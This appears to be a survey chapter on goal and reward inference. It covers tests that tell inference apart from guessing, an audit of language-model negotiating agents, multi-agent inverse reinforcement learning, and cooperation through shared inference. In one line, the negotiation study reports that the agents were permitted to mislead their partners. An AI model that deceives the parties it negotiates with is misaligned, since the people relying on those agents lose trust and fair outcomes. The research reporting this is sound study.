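A model can often name the right goal without inferring it from the demonstrator's behaviour. If most people in a kitchen are preparing a meal, a model that always answers "prepare a meal" will usually be right. The following tests help distinguish inference from this kind of guessing.

| Test | If the model infers the goal | If the model guesses |
|---|---|---|
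| Score its answers against a goal it cannot see | It does better than always naming the commonest goal | It does no better |
| Stop the path early | Its accuracy rises as informative actions arrive | Its accuracy hardly depends on the path |
| Change the partner | Its predictions adjust to the new partner's preferences | It goes on predicting what the old partner would do |
| Remove the actions that reveal the goal | It becomes less certain | It gives the same answer with the same confidence |
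| Compare what it says with what it does | It helps with the goal it named | It names one goal and helps with another |

The choice of baseline matters in the first test. Saad and colleagues also asked the language models whether each instruction was clear. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o must have called all 20 instructions unclear, because it identified all 12 unclear ones but was right about only 12 overall.

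Testing methods on partial paths is useful because many perform similarly by the end of the path. In Doering and colleagues' study, a method that ignored the current path and guessed the agent's most frequent destination was right 12.3 per cent of the time for familiar agents. The structured network scored 13.9 per cent after a tenth of the path, so at that point it was probably relying mostly on the agent's history. Its score of 36.3 per cent at the halfway point must have come largely from the path.

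A mismatch between words and actions is harder to interpret, because a model may infer the goal correctly and then plan badly. In the scenario with two red doors, DeepSeek-R1 brought only the nearest red key and wrongly claimed that walls made the other one inaccessible. This mistake about the maze doesn't show that the model misunderstood what the person wanted.

### An audit of negotiating agents

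In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both what agents inferred about their partners and how well they cooperated. Pairs of language-model agents negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues to settle. Each agent had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. On one issue, both agents wanted the same outcome. The researchers knew both tables, so they could calculate the value of each of the 3,125 possible deals and check each agent's account of what its partner wanted.

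The agents reached a deal in 96.2 per cent of 160 negotiations, and the transcripts read like competent bargaining. To see whether the deals were good, Li and colleagues compared them with deals drawn at random from those both sides would have accepted.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side could gain without the other losing | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best outcome on the issue where both agreed | 23.4% | 24.8% |
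| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The agents did somewhat better than chance on total value, but no better than a random choice on the issue where they wanted the same outcome. Allowing them to mislead their partners made little difference, so deception was not the main cause of these poor results.

Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and had a language model answer 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one thing at a time. When the model took the place of one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among the five issues. Its confidence barely indicated whether it was right, averaging 0.537 for correct answers and 0.520 for wrong ones.

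The most revealing test presented the model as an outside reader with its own interests in deals of this kind. Only those interests changed, not the transcript, so the model's view of the partner should have stayed the same. Other tests changed the tone of the partner's messages without changing the offers, and described the partner as senior or junior.

| What the model was given | Partner's top priority correct |
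|---|---|
| Interests that matched the partner's | 66.6% |
| Interests opposed to the partner's | 51.6% |
| Assertive messages | 52.5% |
| Accommodating messages | 47.2% |
| A partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| A partner described as junior | 52.8% |

The model's own interests had about three times as much effect as the partner's tone. Li and colleagues call this projection, meaning that the model partly assumed the partner shared its wants. Projection gives the right answer when the two agree, so a test in which everyone has similar preferences will make a model look better at inference than it is. Testing each model with partners who share its preferences and partners who don't would expose the problem.

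Li and colleagues also had the model answer as each negotiator and say what the partner believed about that negotiator's priorities. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although those beliefs were correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. They conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they infer each other's priorities. A simpler explanation is that one model answered all the questions, including those about what the partner believed, so the match may mostly reflect how consistently it reads the same transcript.

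Stated beliefs are also hard to compare with actions, because a single model answered the questions for negotiators from two model families. The model that answered was therefore not always the one that had negotiated. The study also doesn't show that better inference would have produced better deals. The half of negotiations with the more accurate answers lost 20.0 per cent of the available value, compared with 21.3 per cent for the other half. Asking the questions again without the most informative offers would show how much of the model's accuracy came from the partner's behaviour.

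### Speed, coverage and guarantees

The clearest advantage of training is speed. AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose and weigh explanations afresh for each question, needed about 178 trillion calculations per household question with Qwen3-4B and was right 54.7 per cent of the time. MindZero needed about 13 trillion with the same model and was right 72.7 per cent of the time. AutoToM reached 80.2 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash, but the researchers considered it too slow to guide a helper that has to respond at every step.

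A trained model can also infer goals in situations that are hard to describe to a planner. MindZero's grid version works from an image of the scene, and its household version can propose combinations of objects and quantities that nobody listed in advance.

A designer who trains a network instead of using an inverse planner loses a reason to expect the right answer in an unfamiliar situation. If someone builds a wall across the campus, an inverse planner with an updated map can work out new routes. Its probabilities will still be correct as long as its model of the demonstrator and its priors are right and the true goal is on its list. A trained network has no such guarantee, and its accuracy on test data is evidence only about situations like those in the test. Doering and colleagues' network also has a fixed output for each of its 24 destinations, so it could not predict a new café as the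 destination without a change to its design.

The training can also fail. When the researchers applied MindZero to Llama-3.2-3B, the speed-up on household tasks was only 4.3 per cent. The model could not write its answers in the required format, so they first trained it on answers from a larger model. They suspect that it learned the poor quality of those answers along with the format.

A designer could combine the two approaches by having a trained model propose a few goals and a planner check them against the observed actions. The planner would then have far fewer goals to consider and could reject proposals that fit the behaviour badly.

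## Demonstrators who respond to one another

When several agents act together, the best action for each depends on what it expects the others to do. An observer therefore has to consider what an agent expected as well as what it wanted.

Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, approach a junction where neither has priority. If Ann waits, she loses 1 and Ben drives through. If she goes and Ben brakes, he loses 2 because he is in a hurry. If she goes and he doesn't brake, they collide and each lose 20. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

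| | Ben is ready to brake | Ben will not brake |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes** | 0, −2 | −20, −20 |
| **Ann waits** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

Ann waits, either out of courtesy or because she fears a collision. If she cares only about herself and thinks Ben will fail to brake with probability q, going is worth −20q to her and waiting is worth −1, so she should wait when q is above 0.05. If she cares about Ben's payoff as much as her own, going is worth −2 at best and waiting is still worth −1, so she should wait even if she is certain that he would brake.

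An observer who knows that Ann was certain Ben would brake can conclude from her waiting that she is courteous. If she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that he wouldn't, the observer learns nothing about her courtesy, because a selfish driver would have waited too. At the next junction, a courteous Ann will probably wait again, while a fearful one will go as soon as the other car slows down.

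### The equilibrium assumption

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function for each member of a group from how they behave together. The observer rarely knows what each agent expected the others to do, so most methods assume that the group is playing an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Under this assumption, an observer who sees Ann wait and Ben drive on can treat her as having correctly predicted what he would do.

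One problem is that the same rewards can lead to opposite behaviour, because there can be many equilibria. If both drivers are selfish, it is an equilibrium for Ann to go and Ben to brake, and also for Ann to wait and Ben not to brake. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, since Ann would also wait for Ben if she were courteous. *DIML* (2026) describes this ambiguity about rewards as a central theme of the field. It adds to the ambiguity that exists even with a single demonstrator, as in the corridor with two doors.

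Researchers often use the quantal response equilibrium, a version of equilibrium that allows for errors. Each agent follows the Boltzmann formula, with values that depend on the other agents' policies. The game can then have a single equilibrium, but only if the agents choose randomly enough. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, each hunter goes for the stag about 45 per cent of the time in the only equilibrium at β = 1. At β = 5, there is one equilibrium in which both hunters nearly always go for the stag and another in which they almost never do.

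The other problem is that people who have just met may not be in any equilibrium. Suppose Ben has slowed down and is ready to brake. Ann is selfish but still afraid that he won't brake, so she waits, although she would have done better to go. An observer who sees that Ben is ready to brake, and who assumes an equilibrium, will wrongly conclude that Ann is courteous.

### Learning from a group's behaviour

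In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) adapted GAIL for groups of agents. They train one policy for each agent, usually against a separate discriminator for each. The designer can assume that the agents' rewards are identical, opposite or have no fixed relationship. Part of their theory assumes that the inferred rewards lead to only one equilibrium, which they acknowledge is not always true.

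In one test, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal but could not move, and had to guide a listener who could. The version of the method that assumed shared rewards matched the expert demonstrators after 200 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning was still far from matching them after 400. In another test, simulated two-legged walkers had to carry a long plank over bumpy ground after learning from ten demonstrations on flat ground. They failed 26.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent for behavioural cloning.

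These results show that the method can imitate a group's behaviour, but not that it can explain it. When training succeeds, the programs can no longer distinguish the learned policies from the demonstrators, so the programs' scores contain little information about what each agent wants.

Later work has tried to infer rewards in general-sum games, where the agents' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. Drivers all want to avoid a collision, but each would like to go first. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, introduced a method called MAMQL, which learns the value of each agent's actions averaged over what the others are likely to do:

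Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ

At the junction, a selfish Ann's average value for going is −20q. MAMQL models her choices with the Boltzmann formula, using these averages, and then searches for a reward function that would produce them.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on four simulated cars at a four-way junction. Each car earned 2 points for reaching its destination and lost 4 in a collision, and discounting gave each a reason to hurry. MAMQL's learned policies averaged 1.71, almost the same as the demonstrators' 1.72. Behavioural cloning scored −0.14, and MA-AIRL, a multi-agent version of the AIRL method that GRAIL uses, scored −1.62. MAMQL did less well in Overcooked, a cooking game, where it scored 13.2 and the demonstrators scored 24.3. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases the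 Boltzmann formula can't represent.

### Teammates who have just met

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, object to the assumption that teammates know each other's rewards from the start. People may be working together for the first time, misread one another, and keep adapting as they go. Their method, MIRL-ToM, tries to reconstruct what each agent believed about its teammates at each moment:

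1. The designer lists candidate profiles, which are reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. In a rescue team, one profile might care only about finding victims and another about answering calls for help.
2. The observer gives each profile a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the teammate's actions. The result is an estimate of what the agent working with that teammate believed at each step.
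3. To infer one agent's reward, the observer starts with a guess and simulates the agent's behaviour. In the simulation, the teammates act according to the beliefs from step 2.
4. The observer compares the simulation with the recording, for example by counting how often the agent searches or waits. It adjusts the guess until the two are similar, and then does the same for the next agent.

At the junction, the profiles could be "will brake" and "won't brake". Suppose q, Ann's probability that Ben won't brake, starts at 0.2, and that 90 per cent of drivers who will brake slow down early, but only 10 per cent of those who won't. If Ben slows down early, q falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. A selfish Ann would then go, so if she waits she is probably courteous. If Ben does not slow down early, q rises to 0.69. A selfish Ann would then wait too, so waiting is no evidence of courtesy.

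The conclusion depends on the prior the observer attributes to Ann. If her prior had been 0.5, seeing Ben slow down would have reduced q only to 0.1, and a selfish Ann would still have waited.

Wu and colleagues tested MIRL-ToM on a simulated search-and-rescue team with a Medic and an Explorer. Only the Medic could treat victims and call for help, and the two had to be in the same place to evacuate anyone. The observer saw 16 runs of 25 steps each. The agents in these runs knew each other's rewards, but the observer did not rely on this. The table shows some of the weights in the Medic's reward function. In the last column, the observer had to consider three possible profiles for each agent: one focused on tasks, one on helping the teammate and one with no goals.

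| What the Medic values | True weight | Inferred with the Explorer's true reward | Inferred with the three profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the method can recover the agents' rewards, but the recovered rewards only loosely match the true ones. The method gives waiting about the same weight as evacuating victims, although the Medic's true reward for evacuation is 21 times as large. The Medic often has to wait because it can't evacuate anyone without the Explorer, and the method seems to have treated some of that waiting as a preference. The weights are almost as far off when the observer is given the teammate's reward, so not knowing that reward doesn't explain the error.

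The method was better at reproducing behaviour. Wu and colleagues summed the differences between the simulated and recorded counts. For the Medic, the total was 4.5 with the three profiles, compared with 2.4 for new runs with the true rewards and 30.6 for an agent with opposite goals. The choice of profiles mattered a great deal. When the observer assumed that each agent expected its teammate's goals to be the opposite of what they really were, the inferred weights never converged.

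In a further test, the agents had to infer each other's rewards during the task. Each began by giving equal probability to its teammate having its true reward, the opposite reward or no goals. The difference in behaviour was only 2.6 for both the Medic and the Explorer. Wu and colleagues do not report the inferred weights, so the test shows that MIRL-ToM can reproduce the behaviour of new teammates, but not that it can identify their rewards.

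### Separating self-interest from concern for others

Even if the observer knows what Ann expected, it may not be able to tell whether she waited for Ben's sake or her own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide each agent's reward into its own interest and a weighted concern for the others:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' r)

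Here rᵢ is agent i's own interest and λᵢ is its level of altruism. At λᵢ = 0 the agent is selfish, at λᵢ = 1 it cares about the others' average interest as much as its own, and at a negative λᵢ it is willing to give up some of its own interest to harm them.

Suppose Ann is certain that Ben would brake if she went, and the observer infers from how often she waits that waiting is worth 1 more to her than going. She may lose 1 by waiting but weigh Ben's loss of 2 from braking as heavily as her own (λ = 1). Or she may be selfish and enjoy the pause, which is worth 1 to her. Watching the same pair at the same junction for longer won't show which explanation is right. Watching Ann with Cara, who would lose 4 by braking, helps.

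| | Value of waiting for Ben | Value of waiting for Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Ann loses 1 by waiting, λ = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ann gains 1 by waiting, λ = 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Ann waits more reliably for Cara than for Ben, the observer has evidence of altruism. To use it, the observer needs to know how much a delay matters to Ben and to Cara, so it has to watch them with other drivers too.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that regrouping agents can solve the problem in general. If the observer sees every agent in two different groups, it can work out the altruism levels exactly and each agent's own interest up to a constant. For a task that takes n agents, n + 1 are enough, so three drivers could provide the evidence if they meet in all three possible pairs. The agents' behaviour also has to differ enough between groups. If Cara drove exactly like Ben and had the same interests, watching Ann with Cara would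 add nothing to watching Ann with Ben.

The proof assumes that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium and know one another's interests, which is the assumption Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. If Cara is Ann's friend, Ann might wait for Cara more often than for Ben, even if a delay would be no worse for Cara than for Ben.

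Other recent work finds limits on what a single group's behaviour can reveal. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that even when two agents have exactly opposite interests, their equilibrium behaviour identifies a unique reward only under certain conditions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims to find a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic responses, rather than the exact reward.

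Villin and Dimitrakakis's main method first estimates each agent's policy, then favours rewards under which that policy is close to a Boltzmann response to the others. It does not require the demonstrators to be in an exact equilibrium. They tested it on randomly generated three-player games, using four agents who could form four different groups of three. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating the agents' altruism levels was 0.352 with demonstrations from one group and 0.024 with the same total number of demonstrations from all four.

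A second method, which assumes that the agents are in an exact quantal response equilibrium, had an error of only 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. This assumption was correct because the researchers generated the demonstrations from such equilibria. So one group can be enough for a good estimate when the observer's assumptions about behaviour are strong and correct. The method was less reliable in four-player games.

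They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The observer had to infer what each chef wanted. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner whose level of altruism they could choose, and compared how well a chef did with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in own interests | Error in how well the chef did |
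|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

Most of the improvement came from using demonstrations by the chefs in different pairs, since the main method was only moderately better than MAMQL when both used demonstrations from one pair. Making the MAMQL-based partner more altruistic didn't help the chef working with it do better, and sometimes made the chef do worse. An AI partner can't reliably help another agent if it has misunderstood what that agent wants, however much weight it gives to the agent's interests. The chefs and their rewards were artificial, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

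### Who is on whose side

An agent's concern for others can also depend on who they are. If Ann lets Ben through and then cuts in front of Cara, she may be travelling with Ben. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) developed an observer that infers such alliances from behaviour. They argue that equilibrium analysis can't explain an agent who accepts a worse outcome to help a teammate, and gives no clear way to choose among many equilibria.

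Their observer considers different ways of dividing the agents into teams. For each division, it assumes that team members plan as if a single agent controlled them all to maximise their total reward. An agent outside the team predicts what the others will do and chooses its best response. The observer then uses the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule to see which division best predicts the agents' moves.

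Shum and colleagues tested this with a spatial version of the Stag Hunt, in which three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter who catches a hare gets 1 point. To catch a stag, at least two hunters have to reach it at the same moment, and they then share 20 points. The researchers showed nine scenes to 37 people, who rated how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating.

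The observer's inferences were close to people's ratings, and a single move was often enough to reveal the teams. In one scene, hunter A seemed to be following B towards a stag, but then turned back for a hare. After that, neither people nor the observer inferred that the two were cooperating. In another scene, people recognised cooperation sooner than the observer did, and a higher prior on cooperation narrowed the gap.

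The observer's predictions of the hunters' next moves also had a correlation above 0.7 with people's predictions. A version in which hunters responded to one another but never planned as a team did worse. However, teammates in these scenes always had to converge on the same stag, so a simple rule based on who was heading for the same place might have matched people's judgements too. The method would also be hard to use with large groups, because the number of ways to divide agents into teams rises from five for three agents to 115,975 for ten.

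### Teammates whose intentions change

Agents on the same team can be trying to do different things. In *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022), Alice and a robot, Rob, have to carry heavy boxes that neither can lift alone. If Alice goes to one box and Rob to another, both waste time until one joins the other. An observer that assumes they share an intention might conclude that one of them doesn't want to help.

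Seo and Unhelkar's method, Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), models each agent as having its own intention, which can change at any step. It learns how each agent acts under a given intention and how that intention changes in response to events. It can then estimate an agent's intention at each step from the agent's actions. People only have to label the intentions in some of the recordings, and BTIL infers the rest.

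In a simulated version of the box task, the teammates had mismatched intentions in 49 per cent of the training recordings. BTIL learned from 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled recordings. When the researchers specified how intentions changed, it got the target wrong in about 15 per cent of steps, compared with about 30 per cent when it had only the labelled recordings. Song and colleagues' method, which also had only the labelled recordings, did no better than an observer that assumed random actions.

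Seo and Unhelkar then collected recordings of 33 people working with an AI-controlled Rob. The recordings covered the box task and a similar one with light rubbish bags that either teammate could carry alone. The participants marked their intended destination on the screen, so the researchers could check BTIL's estimates. The table shows how often the estimates were wrong.

| Training recordings with labels | Heavy boxes | Light bags |
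|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 30% |
| Half | 16% | 35% |
| One fifth | 20% | 42% |
| None, assuming random actions | 72% | 77% |

BTIL still did much better than the random-action baseline when people had labelled only a fifth of the recordings. This is useful evidence because people behave less regularly than simulated agents. However, having to mark a destination may have made participants plan more deliberately, which could have made their intentions easier to infer.

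## When both agents use the same method of inference

Most of the observers described so far watch other agents from the outside. The problem changes when two agents each try to infer what the other is doing. Each agent's next move depends on what it has inferred, and the other agent will treat that move as further evidence.

Suppose Mia and Tom are clearing a room and can't talk. There is a sofa by the window and a table by the door, and each takes two people to lift. They don't mind which they move first, as long as they both go to the same one. Mia takes a step towards the window. Tom should join her if he thinks they are moving the sofa, and Mia should carry on if she expects him to think so. She can avoid reasoning endlessly about what he thinks she thinks, and so on, if they both interpret steps in the same way and each knows that the other does.

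### What the agents have to share

A common inference mechanism is a way of reading actions that each agent uses and expects the other to use. It requires four things:

- both agents have the same model of how goals produce actions;
- both start with the same prior;
- both see the same events;
- each expects all of this of the other.

Suppose Mia and Tom both assume that someone moving the sofa steps towards the window with probability 0.8, and that someone moving the table does so with probability 0.2. Both give the sofa and the table a prior of 0.5. After Mia steps towards the window, Tom's probability that she is moving the sofa is 0.8. Mia can do the same calculation, so she knows what Tom believes without any sign from him. She can also work out that Tom expects her to reach this figure, and further layers of the same reasoning still give 0.8.

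Over a longer period, they both compute

P(goal | history) ∝ P(goal) × the product, over all steps, of P(Mia's action | goal) × P(Tom's action | goal)

Mia treats her own steps as evidence about what the pair is doing, without using her private knowledge of which piece she had in mind. This keeps her belief the same as her partner's, since both arrive at the belief that a bystander with the same model and prior would have.

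When two agents draw the same conclusion from the same evidence by the same method, their agreement does not make the conclusion more likely to be right. Suppose Mia and Tom see the owner of a room make a gesture, and each becomes 80 per cent sure that the owner prefers the sofa. Someone who counted these as two independent opinions would put the probability at 94 per cent, even though both opinions rest on one gesture.

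### What goes wrong when one is missing

If the agents have different models, they can draw different conclusions from the same step. Tom might think that Mia wanders a lot, and assume probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. He would then be only 55 per cent sure of the sofa when Mia expects him to be 80 per cent sure. The mismatch would be worse if Mia had stepped towards the window to leave Tom room at the near end of the table, and assumed that anyone would read her step that way. She would then be confident that Tom knew she meant the table, when he was actually confident that she meant the sofa.

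Different priors can leave two agents stuck in disagreement. Suppose someone told Tom that the table was going first, so he starts with a probability of only 0.1 for the sofa. Mia's step raises it to 0.31, and he heads for the door while she continues to the window. In each further round, one of them steps towards the window and the other towards the door. That combination is equally likely whichever piece they are moving, so neither changes their mind. If Tom had stood still and watched Mia take two more steps, his probability for the sofa would have risen to 0.88.

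Tom may also be looking at his phone when Mia moves. His estimate then stays at 0.5, while she expects it to be 0.8. This does no harm if she notices that he wasn't watching, because she can leave that step out of her calculation.

Even when the agents' beliefs match, they can fail to coordinate if they don't expect the match. Mia may suspect that Tom pays no attention to her and always starts with whatever is nearest the door. If she thinks this is 60 per cent likely, she does better to turn back to the table. But Tom has read her first step as she would have, so he goes to the sofa.

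### Agreeing on a target that nobody chose

Inverse planning normally looks for a goal that the demonstrator already has. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (Tang, Stacy and colleagues, 2020), the agents have no shared goal to discover. They are hunters in a real-time game who have to work together to catch one of several equally good targets. Each hunter imagines "We", a single agent that controls all the hunters as if they were parts of its body, and tries to infer what We is chasing. It repeats these steps:

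1. It draws a target at random, according to its current beliefs about what We is chasing.
2. It plans the best way for all the hunters to catch that target, and carries out its own part of the plan.
3. It observes what every hunter did, including itself.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and draws again.

Mia and Tom could use this method to choose between the sofa and the table. At first each picks one at random, so half the time they step in opposite directions and learn nothing. Once they happen to step towards the window together, the probability they assign to the sofa rises to 0.94, and each picks it with that probability in the next round. Both treat the coincidence as evidence of a joint goal, and acting on that evidence soon leads them to share one.

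Tang and colleagues tested how well this works under less favourable conditions. In the first experiment, they gave the hunters more and more equally good targets to choose from, and the hunters could still settle on one. Two hunters who choose at random among eight targets will pick the same one only an eighth of the time, but they can learn even from a mismatch. Suppose there are eight pieces of furniture, and a mover steps towards the right one with probability 0.8 and is equally likely to step towards any of the others. If Mia and Tom go to different pieces, those two pieces end up with a probability of 0.45 each and the other six share the remaining 0.10, so one mismatch reduces eight options to about two.

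In the second experiment, each hunter had only an approximate model of its partner. The third added noise to what the hunters perceived, so that they no longer saw exactly the same events. Tang and colleagues report that the method was robust to both changes.

These results suggest that agents can coordinate with models and observations that only roughly match, but the partner was still a hunter who reasoned about what We was chasing. The experiments did not test what happens when the hunters start with conflicting priors, or when one of them doesn't think in terms of a joint goal.

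### Dividing the work in a kitchen

Many tasks go faster when people divide them up, but some, like moving a sofa, need everyone at once. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for agents to decide when to divide the work and when to do it together. They tested it in simulated kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked. To make a salad, for example, the cooks have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put them on a plate and carry the plate to a marked square. The cooks know the recipe and can see the whole kitchen, but they can't communicate and have never trained together.

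Each cook considers every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four, two in which they split the work and two in which they both do the same sub-task. The prior favours sub-tasks that the cooks can finish quickly. After each step, each cook uses the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule to update the probability of every allocation.

Suppose all four allocations start equally likely, and a cook steps towards the food it is working on with probability 0.8 and towards the other food with probability 0.2. The first cook steps towards the tomato and the second towards the lettuce. The allocation that matches these steps now has a probability of 0.64. The reverse allocation has 0.04, and the two allocations in which both cooks work on the same food have 0.16 each.

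The cook then acts on the most likely allocation. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it predicts where the other cook will go and plans a route that stays out of its way. If they share a sub-task, it plans for both as if one controller were moving them, and carries out its own part. This lets the cooks pass food across a counter that neither can cross.

Like Mia, each cook updates only on the history that everyone can see and ignores its private knowledge of its own intention. Two copies can still end up with different beliefs, though the gap is small. Each cook computes the values of actions for itself, using a planner that explores partly at random, so their models of how goals produce actions differ slightly.

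Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four alternatives:

- Uniform Priors updates in the same way, but starts with every allocation equally likely.
- Fixed Beliefs has the same prior as Bayesian Delegation, but never updates it.
- Divide and Conquer rules out any allocation in which two cooks share a sub-task.
- Greedy does whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores what the other cook is doing.

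They used three recipes in three kitchens. One kitchen was open, one had a divider with a narrow gap, and one had a divider all the way across. Each run ended after 100 steps if the dish was not ready. In the table, every cook has a partner of its own kind. A shuffle is an action that undoes the previous one, as when two people in a corridor keep dodging to the same side.

| Method | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks completed | Shuffles | Steps, three cooks |
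|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 |

Bayesian Delegation was the fastest, but with two cooks most of its advantage seems to come from its prior, which expects the quickest sub-tasks to come first. Fixed Beliefs, which makes no inferences during the task, needed only 2.3 more steps than Bayesian Delegation, while Uniform Priors, which makes inferences without the prior, needed 15 more. Two cooks who share the prior already agree on a lot before either moves.

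Inference matters more when the prior doesn't determine which plan the cooks should follow. Once they have chopped the ingredients for a salad, they can combine and plate them in three different orders. With a divider all the way across the kitchen, neither cook can finish alone, so both have to choose the same order. Cooks that don't update their beliefs can do this only by luck. Sometimes one holds a plate and the other a lettuce, and neither puts its item down for the other to pick up. The margin over Fixed Beliefs also grew to nearly seven steps with three cooks.

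Another reason Greedy and Divide and Conquer did poorly is that they can't represent a shared sub-task. They therefore failed in the fully divided kitchen, where the cooks had to pass food across the counter.

In the 2020 version of *Too Many Cooks*, Wang and colleagues also report an experiment in which the method's inferences about the cooks' intentions were similar to those of people watching. They acknowledge that the method scales poorly to larger teams. Four cooks with three sub-tasks have 81 possible allocations, and each cook has to plan for all the others as well as itself. The method also can't detect when a cook has finished its part of a shared sub-task, so a cook that has passed a tomato across the counter doesn't know that it could now fetch a plate.

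### Two agents and two buttons

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) studies a similar problem using active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions to reach outcomes they prefer and to reduce uncertainty. Two agents start on opposite sides of a small maze that has a red button and a blue one. They succeed if both go to the same button. Each agent keeps a probability for every combination of choices, such as "both press red" or "I press red and the other presses blue".

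In the leaderless version, the agents have identical models and give red and blue equal probability. An agent that sees the other approach the red button becomes more confident that red is the joint goal. It carries this belief over to the next trial, but Maisto and colleagues cap its probability at 0.7 so that the agents can still revise the belief.

Over 100 repetitions, the pairs did poorly in the first trials and almost perfectly once they had settled on a colour. Their beliefs started out identical, diverged, and then converged again. Sharing a belief was not enough in the early trials, because a 50/50 belief gave neither agent a reason to choose one button over the other. In a longer run, Maisto and colleagues occasionally switched one agent's belief to the other colour. The pair usually made a few errors and then agreed again.

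The agents also learned after each trial whether they had succeeded, so they might have coordinated by trial and error. To check this, Maisto and colleagues ran a version in which the agents still received this feedback but could not infer anything from each other's positions. Performance dropped sharply, and the agents kept switching between colours, so their coordination had depended mostly on inference. The setting still made the task easier, because each agent sent its position and action directly to the other, which did not have to work them out from what it saw.

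In the leader-follower version, only the leader knows that the goal is for both agents to press the red button. The leader can take a three-move route through the middle of the maze, but the first two moves are the same for both buttons, so the follower learns nothing about the goal until the last move. A five-move route around the edge makes sense only if the goal is red, so the follower can infer the goal from the first move.

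The leader usually took the longer route in the first five trials, and from about the tenth it was more likely to take the shorter one. Maisto and colleagues note that people in a similar experiment also gave up the longer route once they thought their partner knew the goal. The leader signalled without being programmed to, because its model contains one joint goal that covers both agents' actions. The follower's uncertainty therefore counts as uncertainty in the leader's own model, and the leader acts to reduce it. When the researchers removed the part of the formula that gives weight to reducing uncertainty, the leader took the longer route less often and the pair took more trials to coordinate.

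### Without a shared model of the task

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, object that interactive inference assumes both agents have the same goal. It also relies on a model designed for a task where an agent's position reveals its goal. Their agent keeps its beliefs separate from those it attributes to its partner, so it can represent a partner that knows less than it does or has a different goal. To plan, it predicts the partner's likely actions, given the partner's goals and beliefs, then works out its own best response to each, looking up to three steps ahead.

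They tested this agent on a three-by-three grid with a partner that did not reason about anyone's beliefs. In the first task, the two started in opposite corners and had to swap places. The shortest route for both ran through the centre, and agents that collided there got stuck permanently. Two ordinary agents collided, but the new agent predicted that its partner would take the centre and went around.

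In the second task, the two agents knew of one apple, which was equally far from both. Two ordinary agents both went for it, and only one got it. The new agent left that apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another. Finding it was partly luck, because an empty orchard square had only a 25 per cent chance of producing an apple at each step.

These are very small demonstrations. Pitliya and colleagues describe how each task turned out but give no averages over repeated runs. They also told the agent its partner's goal, so it didn't have to infer it.

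They never paired two of the new agents either, and that case could be difficult. Each would expect the other to go straight through the centre, as an ordinary agent does, so both would go around. The centre would be left empty, and they might still get in each other's way. An agent that assumes its partner is simpler than itself avoids the mistake of assuming that everyone thinks alike, but its assumption is wrong when the partner is its own copy.

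### Copies and strangers

Coordination is easier when agents share an inference method, because they don't need a language, an agreed plan, or many layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs. If a company runs a warehouse with identical robots, the assumption that they all reason alike is roughly true, so testing each robot with a copy of itself is a fair test. The test is less informative about how a robot would do with another company's robots or with people.

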